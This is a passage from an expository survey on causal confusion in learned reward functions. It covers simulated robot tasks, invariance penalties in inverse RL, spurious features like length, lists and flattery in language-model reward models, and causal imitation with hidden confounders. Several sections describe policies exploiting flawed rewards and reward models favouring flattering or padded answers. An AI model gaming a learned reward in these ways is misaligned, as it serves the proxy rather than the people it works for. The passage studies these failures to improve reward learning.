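A learned reward is tested more severely than a cloned policy, because training a new policy on it involves searching for the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be far from anything in the data. Even a tiny weight on a spurious feature can then dominate the reward if the policy can push that feature to extreme values. In a simulator, researchers know the true reward, so they can measure how much the learned reward differs from it.

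### High accuracy, poor behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards learned from preferences, a method that developers also use to tune language models. A person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. The method assumes that they pick B with probability exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is a trajectory's total reward. It then looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. Under this assumption, if B's total is higher by 2, the person picks B 88% of the time.

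The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To obtain good and bad trajectories, Tien and colleagues replaced anywhere from none to all of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. They labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

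In each pair of numbers below, the first is for a policy trained on the learned reward and the second for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

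The learned rewards ranked almost all unseen pairs correctly, but each one scored the worse policy above the better one. The policy training had therefore worked, and the problem was with the learned rewards.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torque, but the learner's inputs also included the joints' angles and angular velocities. High velocity was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the learned reward gave velocity a small positive weight. Spinning then produced velocities far beyond any in that data. Removing such distractors (inputs that do not affect the true reward) drastically improved the policy, which did worse the more distractors remained.

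Feeding failed for a different reason. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a genuine reward feature, but nearly all the trajectories approached from the front, where moving further in one direction always brings the spoon closer. The learned reward kept increasing with movement in that direction, so the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing distractors did not help, and even a method that selected exactly the right features could make this mistake.

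In Itch Scratching, the robot has to touch the target with limited force, at a point some distance from the last contact. The learner had all the information needed to infer this, but failed even without distractors. It did much better when Tien and colleagues added one input showing whether a scratch had just occurred. The list of candidate features can therefore matter as much as the method for choosing among them.

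### Noise, missing features and attempted repairs

Tien and colleagues also simulated people who choose noisily, give slightly less weight to earlier events, skip pairs in which both trajectories are bad, or make a mistake 10% of the time. All four behaviors made the resulting policies worse, although the learned rewards remained highly accurate on unseen pairs. Rewards learned from the people who chose noisily or skipped pairs were at least as accurate as those learned from perfect labels.

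A standard measure of the distance between two rewards shows how this can happen. On the training trajectories in Feeding, the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect choices (0.136 against 0.165), but on the trajectories that arose during policy training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Held-out accuracy reflects only the distance on the training trajectories.

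Missing reward features can be even more harmful. In a separate Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depends on, but only 4% of the time when they left out the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled the food on the way. Without the food information, the learned reward put extra weight on distance to the mouth, and on a joint angle and two action components that did not affect the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a feature can be necessary for learning the reward even if the policy doesn't need it to perform the task.

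More data of the same kind did not reliably help. In Reacher, increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's true score fell from −11.9 to −42.7. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution made its performance worse, because it learned to exploit the penalty as well. Tien and colleagues also tried 50 rounds of collecting new trajectories from the current policy, labelling them and retraining, but the policy still performed poorly even though accuracy stayed high.

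HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the learner. With the largest dataset, the learned reward ranked the better policy higher. The policy trained on this reward still did badly, but here the likely cause was the policy training.

### When the spurious goal is in the data

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted spurious features in six small grid tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal, go to a door or pick up a key. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. On a good trajectory, the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, so calm water is a sign of success. A learner could conclude that the point is to keep the water still,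 which the agent can do anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is in one place or the key is yellow 90% of the time during training, but this pattern doesn't hold in the test.

At most 10% of the trajectories had low rewards, to imitate settings where serious failures are too costly to record. This makes the confusion between calm water and success worse, because few trajectories stop in the wrong place, and those are the ones that would distinguish the two.

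Their remedy keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the new trajectory whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, collects enough comparisons to place it in the list, and infers how it compares with all the others. In a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, this raised the average return over five runs from 8.7 ± 12.8 with the standard method to 17.7 ± 2.0. The standard method's returns varied widely because some runs learned the right goal and others the spurious one. In a larger comparison, 6 of 25 runs failed with the standard method and 2 of 25 with the new one, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.08).

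The standard method still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and became as consistent as the new method only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, counting only the 150 pairs that their method started with. Their method also used 150 further comparisons for ranking, so the standard method used five times as many comparisons in total.

The problem persists in recent work. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards on comparisons in which an object's size mattered but its colour was correlated with its size, then swapped the colours. Their method also uses a short reason for each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box", and was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives after such shifts. The additional information comes from people's stated reasons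 rather than from differences between people.

### Adding the invariance penalty

Unlike these experiments, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) compares demonstrators. It uses adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from the learner's, and the learner's policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrators'. Ovinnikov and Buhmann added the IRM penalty to the discriminator.

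One experiment used ten trajectories to a target on a plane, with an intermediate stop that varied between experts, so the experts really were doing different things. The results are mixed, although the paper reports a consistent benefit from the penalty. It compares four penalty strengths with no penalty under eight training set-ups, and the penalty gave the better average in 16 of the 32 comparisons. The best of the four strengths beat no penalty in seven of the eight set-ups, but we would still expect the best of four to win about 80% of the time if the penalty had no effect.

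The results on four simulated robots were more consistent, and the penalty improved the average in all 16 comparisons. However, Ovinnikov and Buhmann also count the learner's own earlier behaviour as a source of different environments, and the largest gains came from the version that stores this behaviour. These gains do not depend on the demonstrators differing in what they value.

The 2024 method adds the penalty to IRL and is meant to recover a reward that can train new policies. Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested it on a grid where the agent travels from the bottom left to the top right. They gave three groups of experts different preferences so that each group took a different route. The paper reports 40, 10 and 1 trajectories for these groups in the text but 400, 25 and 3 in the figure caption, so the largest group supplied either 78% or 93% of the data.

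Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL fitted the recorded routes too closely, and a standard penalty on large weights did not fix this. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward reflected all the routes, more clearly at a strength of 0.05 than at 0.01. On another grid, five groups of experts with 50 trajectories each moved horizontally towards a shared goal. Only the method with the invariance penalty recovered a reward that rose steadily towards that goal.

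This is the most direct evidence that the method can recover a shared aim, since the experts differed in their preferences and the true goal was known. But Ovinnikov and colleagues judged the rewards by comparing maps by eye. They suggest the better-looking reward would be easier to use if someone added obstacles, but report no such test on the grid. The experiment also tested only whether the penalty removes differences in taste. It couldn't show whether shared habits remain in the reward, because the grids contained nothing like the stairs in the commuter example, which every expert climbs and nobody values.

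### Retraining robots under new physics

For the larger tests, Ovinnikov and colleagues used five simulated robots that have to walk or run. They learned a reward from ten trajectories for each robot using AIRL, which trains a discriminator with a structure designed to make its reward reusable. They then changed the physics, trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, and scored that policy using the true reward. The table gives results after random changes to the robots' body masses, averaged over five training runs, with the spread after each average. The smoothness penalty, a common alternative, stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs.

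| Robot | Demonstrations | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,565 ± 527 | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 3,120 ± 524 | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 ± 2,020 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Ant | 3,168 ± 1,716 | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 ± 2,064 | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

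Without a penalty, the Walker2d and Hopper rewards were almost useless for training a new policy. The invariance penalty raised both scores by more than 3,000, far more than the spread between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues repeated the test with changes to joint range, motor range and friction, and with two other learning methods. The invariance penalty gave the highest average in 55 of the 60 combinations. It also gave clearly better results in a lunar landing task with altered gravity, wind and turbulence.

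The smoothness penalty gave much of the same improvement without comparing demonstrators. It achieved 81% of the invariance penalty's gain on Walker2d and 96% on HalfCheetah, and did slightly better than the invariance penalty on Hopper. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the remaining difference of 774 on Walker2d has a standard error of about 750, so it could easily be chance. Humanoid is the best case for the invariance penalty, because the smoothness penalty did serious harm there. But the invariance penalty's advantage of 656 over no penalty on Humanoid is smaller than its standard error, which is about 790 on the same assumption.

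The choice of settings favoured the invariance penalty too. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried combinations of five invariance strengths and three smoothness strengths, each including zero, and reported the best performers for each robot. Of the 15 possible combinations, 12 include the invariance penalty, two use smoothness alone and one uses neither. If all 15 were equally good, one of the 12 would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results labelled as invariance may also include some smoothness penalty. These problems can't explain the jump from −3 to 4,163, but they weaken the evidence that the invariance penalty works better than the smoothness penalty.

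### Demonstrators who did not differ

For each robot, Ovinnikov and colleagues created the locomotion "experts" from one trained policy by adding random noise to its action with probability 0.3 at each step, so the experts did not have different preferences. They do not say how they divided the ten trajectories into environments. If the noise followed the same rule throughout, any division made without looking at the behaviour would give groups that differed only by chance.

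With enough such data, every feature would be equally invariant, and ICP would return no causes. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, describe the corresponding problem for IRM. They prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the penalty cannot exceed 0.02 in any environment, even if the predictor relies entirely on spurious features. When the environments are very similar, a spurious feature can give a low loss in all of them, so the penalty does little to discourage relying on it.

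The experiment therefore resembles a control in which a researcher assigns demonstrations to environments at random. The penalty still helped, which suggests that it worked at least partly as a general restraint on the discriminator, as the smoothness penalty does.

We also can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the change in physics. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a learned reward can fail to train a new policy even when nothing else changes. They learned rewards from preferences while training a policy, then froze each reward and used it to train new policies from scratch. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer improved its score but made the new policies worse. A likely reason is that the comparisons then came mostly from good behaviour, so the reward gave an untrained policy little guidance.

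Rewards learned from demonstrations can have the same gap, since demonstrations show mostly competent behaviour. *BC-IRL* reports that maximum-entropy methods learn rewards that overfit to the demonstrations and give poor guidance in states the demonstrations do not cover. This could explain why the unpenalised Walker2d reward led to a score of −3. Ovinnikov and colleagues found no significant effect of the penalty on policies trained alongside the reward, only on those trained afterwards under new physics. The low score could therefore come from training a policy from scratch or from the change in physics. If retraining with the unpenalised reward under the original physics also gave a score near zero, the problem would be training from scratch.

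The locomotion results are therefore good evidence that regularising a learned reward makes it more useful for training new policies, but not that the reward depends on the right features. A policy's score cannot show this, because a reward based on a spurious feature can still produce good walking as long as the feature is correlated with walking.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use a task with known reward features and demonstrators who differ in known ways, then check which features the learned reward depends on. It could begin with the commuter example. The table lists six features of a trip and the results we would expect from the earlier analysis of the penalty if the commuters share a starting point and streets.

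| Feature | Who values it | How it varies between commuters | Expected effect of a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the office | everyone, equally | does not vary | keeps it, correctly |
| Climbing the stairs | nobody | does not vary | may keep it, wrongly |
| Passing the river | some like it, others dislike it | varies with taste | drops it, as intended |
| Walking on quiet streets | everyone, to different degrees | varies with taste | drops it, although all value it |
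| Passing a bakery | nobody | varies because some know fewer routes | drops it, correctly |
| Rain | everyone dislikes it | does not vary, and no action affects it | any weight fits |

Rain is a useful check on the experiment because Rolland and colleagues proved that demonstrations cannot reveal the value of a feature like it. A method that appears to recover that value must have taken it from its assumptions.

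The researchers would then change one feature at a time and see whether the learned reward changes. They could, for example, compare two trips that differ only in whether the commuter takes the stairs or a new lift. This test works even if the reward is a neural network with no separate weight for each feature. They could also retrain a policy in the building with the lift to see whether a mistake about the stairs in the learned reward affects behaviour.

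The demonstrators should differ in one respect at a time: where they start, the dynamics they face, their preferences, their skill or their information. The number of demonstrators should range from below to above the number of nuisance dimensions, since the linear theory predicts a threshold there. Three comparisons would address the doubts about the locomotion tests:

- the same penalty with demonstrations assigned to environments at random
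- a smoothness penalty with an equal number of settings to choose from
- a new policy trained under the original conditions

The researchers should choose the penalty strength using held-out demonstrators rather than the true reward in the test, because a real learner would not have that reward.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, come close to part of this design. They use known features and true weights to test whether a robot can recover a reward from uneven demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it.

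In this model, the probability of a trajectory depends on the sum of βᵢθᵢφᵢ over the features, where θᵢ is how much the person values feature i and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Demonstrations determine only the product βᵢθᵢ. A weight of 4 with attention of 0.5 gives the same product as a weight of 1 with attention of 2, and if attention is zero, any weight fits. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than expected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

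Merker and colleagues decide how much variation to expect by simulating policies that value each feature and policies that ignore it. The missing experiment could use the same comparison to deal with shared habits. In a building with no lift, commuters who don't care about the stairs would climb them as often as commuters who value them, so the fact that everyone climbs them would not be evidence either way.

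## Evidence from human preference data

The true reward is unknown for real people, so researchers can only check what a learned reward predicts and how it changes when they edit its inputs. Much of this work uses data from annotators who choose between answers written by language models. The annotators take the place of demonstrators, since each choice is an action that depends on what they value.

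An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number for each answer. Training fits these numbers to the recorded choices, as in the simulated preference experiments. Developers then train another language model to write answers that score highly.

The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so any property that winning answers tend to share can raise the score an answer gets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. This doesn't show that they like lists or jargon for their own sake, because better answers may contain more of both.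 Length and agreement with the user can distort the scores in the same way.

### What choices can identify

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out assumptions under which choices reveal differences in reward. One is that no hidden factor influences both which texts people judge and what they prefer. Medical experts break this assumption if they ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers. Another, called overlap, is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. If complete answers are never short, we cannot tell from the data whether people prefer completeness or length.

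Even when the assumptions hold, choices identify only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any choices. For the same reason, choices don't reveal the role of weather in the driving example.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of poor overlap. They computed choices from a known reward that weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and following instructions at 3/4, then varied the correlation between these two features in the training data. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

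| Correlation in training | Same correlation in the test | Negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The gap between the two tests grows from 4.8 to 9.8 points. Neither feature is spurious here, so the problem is that the model cannot determine how much each one matters. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so strong correlations do occur in real data.

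A second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective. When the prompt type fully determined the annotator's objective, all three of their models scored below 55% on the mismatched combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Mixing the prompts between the two groups improved all three models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave a full treatment of several datasets to future work, but two other papers prove identification theorems for variation across datasets.

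### A recorded bias as the environment

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden features Z, such as correctness and tone, generate the text T through an invertible function, T = g(Z). Its first theorem also uses a surrogate S, a recorded variable that represents the suspected bias, such as answer length. S serves as the environment. Features that depend on S count as spurious, and the learner should keep the rest, Z_C.

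The main condition is sufficient variability, which means that any set of feature values we cannot describe using Z_C alone must differ in probability between at least two values of S. The theorem then applies to a learner that reproduces the joint distribution of T and S while keeping part of its representation independent of S. That part contains exactly the information in Z_C, although it may mix the individual features together.

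The proof is by contradiction. If the learned part depended on a spurious feature, some event defined by the learned part would also involve that feature. By the variability condition, the probability of that event would change with S, but the learned part has the same distribution for every value of S.

The theorem therefore discards everything that varies with S, including things people value. If S is length and complete answers tend to be longer, completeness counts as spurious too.

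One of the paper's experiments seems to have this problem. Each prompt contains a question and the user's opinion about the answer. Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the correct answers when the user was right, and to 20% of the incorrect answers when the user was wrong. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, an answer with the phrase is correct 80% of the time and an answer without it 40% of the time. So if S records whether the phrase is present, correctness depends on S, and the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will keep correctness. To meet the condition, a surrogate would have to be unrelated to quality, as it would be if a researcher decided at random which answers receive the phrase.

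In synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions, the learned features matched the true ones well, with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across different strengths of the planted correlation. In the shoe-review task, the reward model had to prefer the correct classification of each review. During training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative reviews mentioned size.

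| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary model with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method clearly helped, but separating the features explains only part of the gain. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used the whole learned representation, including the supposedly spurious part, reached 55%. So 24 of the 29 points gained over the ordinary model came from changing the representation, and 5 came from dropping the spurious part. Dropping it also reduced a measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15, where 0 means no reliance.

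### Annotators as the environments

The other theorem of Ng and colleagues needs no surrogate and comes closest to the question of what differences between people reveal. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the n hidden features, plus noise. The theorem identifies the features that belong to every annotator's subset, again up to mixing, under four conditions:

- The distribution of an annotator's reward determines its parameters, as it does with Gaussian noise.
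- The texts vary in all n features.
- There are n linearly independent sets of weights among the annotators, which takes at least n annotators.
- Among annotators who use the same features, the weights vary enough that no fixed combination of those features cancels out, except with probability zero.

The proof also limits the learner to representations in which the number of features each annotator uses, and the number all annotators share, are no higher than the true values. A real learner would not know those values.

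Ng and colleagues also require that every annotator respond to every non-spurious feature, and that no spurious feature influence all annotators. Otherwise, the shared features might not be the right ones. A spurious feature that influenced every annotator would be, they write, "indistinguishable from a true causal one".

Suppose there are many annotators in three groups, with weights that differ in size from person to person.

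| Property of the answer | Group A | Group B | Group C | Shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | likes | likes | likes | yes |
| Long | likes | likes | likes | yes |
| Refuses the request | likes | dislikes | dislikes | yes |
| Contains jokes | likes | ignores | dislikes | no |
| Contains lists | ignores | likes | likes | no |

The theorem keeps length as a feature, whether or not it should. It also keeps refusal, on which the groups disagree completely, because a feature only has to matter to everyone, not in the same direction. The learner may recover correctness, length and refusal as a mixture, so an engineer who later decided that length was a bias could not simply delete it.

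Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate, so the annotator theorem has no experimental support. Nobody has checked its conditions on real annotators either.

### How real annotators differ

Recent measurements show that people often disagree when judging model responses. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement also affects how well reward models match human ratings. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward-model scores had a correlation of 0.33 with average human ratings overall, but close to zero in one subset of the most disputed answers.

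Carelessness explains only part of this variation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted disagreements into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the answer. A model that treats disagreement as random noise around one shared reward therefore misrepresents much of the data.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict choices in seven datasets, holding answer length constant. Here are some of these features' effects on how often an answer wins.

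| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |

LMArena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators vote against answers to requests that should have been refused. If we treat each dataset as an environment, the target itself changes between environments, but invariance tests require it to stay the same. Movva and colleagues predicted preferences better when they gave each annotator personal weights for some features, which also suggests that a single reward is too simple.

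They caution that the features they found may not cause the choices. The datasets also differ in what they can measure. For example, if both answers in every pair express secular values, the data cannot show whether annotators prefer traditional values. The groups also often judge different prompts and different kinds of answer, so a difference between two datasets may not reflect a difference between the annotators.

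### Invariance, variability and sufficiency

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use a similar data model. An invertible function combines reward-relevant factors z_c and spurious factors z_nc into a representation of the prompt and answer. The reward depends only on z_c and noise. Environments may change the distribution of the spurious factors and nothing else. A learned representation then matches z_c, up to an invertible transformation, under three conditions:

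- **Variability.** Any event that depends on the spurious factors has different probabilities in at least two environments.
- **Invariance.** The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Sufficiency.** The learned representation contains everything that helps predict the reward, and z_c contains this information and nothing more.

Variability and invariance rule out any dependence of the learned representation on z_nc, by the same contradiction as in the surrogate theorem. Sufficiency then ensures that the representation omits nothing relevant. If it merged two different values of z_c and could still predict the reward, z_c would contain more information than the prediction requires.

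The sufficiency condition is stronger than it looks. If correctness and clarity each add to the reward, a correct but muddled answer may have the same expected reward as a clear but slightly wrong one. If the noise also has the same distribution for all answers, a z_c with nothing superfluous cannot distinguish the two, so it is equivalent to the total reward. In that case, the theorem identifies how good an answer is overall, but not which features make it good.

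The training method does not enforce the invariance condition either. It splits the language model's internal representation into two parts and predicts the reward from the "causal" part alone. It limits how much information each part carries and requires the two together to reconstruct the original representation. It also makes it hard for a second model to predict people's choices from the "non-causal" part. None of these steps uses environment labels, so the method never compares environments. Yang and colleagues assume the theorem's conditions without testing them on the preference data.

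This matters when a bias predicts annotators' choices. If annotators prefer long answers, length helps the second predictor, so training pushes information about length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction requirement then favours storing it in the causal part. Only the limit on information works against this, and that limit also applies to useful features.

The method nevertheless did well in the experiments. The first six rows below give the percentage accuracy on pairs of answers, and the last two give the percentage of edits after which the reward moved in the right direction.

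| Test | Standard reward model | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar benchmarks | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, new benchmarks | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue, familiar benchmarks | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, new benchmarks | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue, familiar, with a planted phrase | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Dialogue, new, with a planted phrase | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Right final answer replaced with a wrong one | 65.0 | 86.1 |
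| Wrong final answer replaced with the right one | 63.7 | 86.6 |

The improvements on ordinary benchmarks are small but consistent. The mathematics pairs compare correct and incorrect solutions, so they don't measure human taste. In dialogue, accuracy mostly measures agreement with recorded human choices. If the people who made those choices share a bias, a reward model with the same bias scores higher.

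In training, Yang and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The result is good evidence that the method resists a simple shortcut whose reliability changes at test time. They also grouped solutions by length and found that the average reward hardly varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to control for length. But this comparison is between different solutions, and they didn't test whether lengthening a given solution changed its reward.

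The edits to final answers are more informative because they change only one feature of the text. They show that the reward model responds to the final answer. The only reason we know it should is that mathematics problems have correct answers, which most questions people ask in conversation do not have.

Language models trained on the new reward also did better. In dialogue, they won 54.8% of comparisons on familiar benchmarks against models trained on the standard reward, and lost 12.1%. However, another language model judged the comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges preferred the more flattering of two answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so people might not prefer the winning answers.

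### When everyone prefers longer answers

Suppose every annotator chooses the longer of two answers 74% of the time. This has at least two possible explanations. Annotators may respond only to completeness, choosing the more complete answer 80% of the time. If the longer answer is also the more complete one in 90% of pairs, they choose it 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Or they may respond to length itself and ignore completeness. The table shows how often they choose the longer answer in each case.

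| Pairs of answers | Annotators respond to completeness | Annotators respond to length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more complete in 90% of pairs | 74% | 74% |
| Longer answer is more complete in 60% of pairs | 56% | 74% |
| Same content, with one answer padded | 50% | 74% |

If the data do not record completeness, adding annotators who judge pairs in which the longer answer is also more complete will never show whether people prefer length or completeness. Only pairs in which the longer answer is just padded can show that. With these pairs, length fails the invariance test if it merely accompanies completeness, but passes if people are biased towards it. Agreement between annotators would then confirm length as a cause of their choices, even though that cause is a bias.

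Bharadwaj and colleagues carried out this kind of intervention. They used a language model to make answers longer, more flattering, vaguer, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then had the model rewrite these answers back, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. People judged 100 pairs for each of the five features, with three judgements per pair.

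On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36). The reward models had therefore learned preferences that people mostly did not show when the content was held roughly constant. Jargon was associated with winning answers in the training data, but this association weakened after the intervention, which suggests that jargon was partly a proxy for something else. The preference for lists became stronger.

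The lists give the best support for the opposing view, that a preference everyone shares is part of what people value. A list can be easier to read, and people who like lists are not making a mistake. Ng and colleagues present the search for shared features as a contribution to learning common human values. Length can also matter in its own right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of summaries, which people want to be more concise than creative writing. A reward model that ignored length would not capture this difference.

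Treating every such preference as a bias can also make reward models agree less with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the answer with the suspect feature was always the rejected one. Across the five features, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had favored lists about as much as people did.

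So it would be wrong to remove a feature merely because it looks superficial. But even when an intervention such as padding shows that a feature causes annotators' choices, they do not necessarily value the feature itself. Annotators who cannot check a medical answer may take length as a sign of care, just as the driver takes ice as a sign that she might crash. They would then choose the padded answer 74% of the time even though they value only being correctly informed.

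Telling the annotators which answer is correct would separate these cases better. If they then stopped favouring the longer answer, they had used length only as evidence of correctness. If they still favoured it among answers they knew to be equally correct, they might enjoy the detail or be following a habit they would disown on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, because deciding which of those choices are mistakes requires an assumption that cannot be inferred from the choices.

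## Other sources of causal information: graphs, instruments and interventions

Padded answers were informative because the researchers changed only one feature. Causal information can also come from prior knowledge of how the data arose, or from a variable that happens to vary as if randomised. Each of these sources requires something that recordings alone do not provide, and most identify something other than the reward.

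### A known causal graph

Imitation can fail when the demonstrator responds to something that also affects the reward but is missing from the recordings. Such a variable is an unobserved confounder. An engineer who can draw the causal graph, hidden variables included, can work out whether imitation is safe anyway. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, gave a criterion for a single action X and an unrecorded reward Y:

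1. Delete the arrows that leave X.
2. Look for a set Z of variables, all available to the imitator before it acts, that blocks every remaining connection between X and Y.
3. If there is such a set, choose each action with the probability P(X | Z) found in the recordings.

Deleting the arrows leaves only connections through shared causes. If Z blocks those, the demonstrator's action, given Z, carries no information about anything else that affects the reward. An imitator that draws its action from the same distribution will therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the reward function is. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee success, although success is sometimes still possible for particular values in the recordings.

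*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates both outcomes with an artificial example. There is a car in front of the driver with probability 0.5, and likewise behind and to the side. A horn sounds exactly when the number of cars is odd, and the driver acts exactly when the horn sounds, but the recordings of the driver have no sound. The reward is 1 for acting when the number is odd or not acting when it is even, and 0 otherwise, so the driver always earns 1.

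- **Imitation is possible** if cameras cover all three positions. The imitator counts the cars, acts when the number is odd, and also earns 1.
- **Imitation is impossible** without the side camera. Whatever the imitator sees, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so every policy earns 0.5.

The imitator does not observe the horn, the direct cause of the driver's action, in either case. An imitator can therefore match a demonstrator's performance without observing what the demonstrator responded to.

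But the criterion requires some knowledge of the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that films traffic from above and misses the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses. Cloning the driver from positions and speeds works if the light affects only the driver's action, but if it also affects the reward directly, cloning can get a reward of 0.5 where the driver gets 1. The engineer therefore has to know which graph is right before applying the criterion, and that depends partly on which features affect the reward.

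Tasks with several actions need a stricter condition. A driver who has heard a traffic report may set off early, so in the recordings her early start is evidence of what she heard. An imitator's random early start carries no such information, so its later decisions suffer. Kumor and colleagues therefore work backwards, replacing the last action with the imitator's policy, then checking the action before it in the altered graph, and so on. They prove that their condition is necessary and sufficient. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an extension in which the imitator knows the general form of the reward and can outperform the demonstrator.

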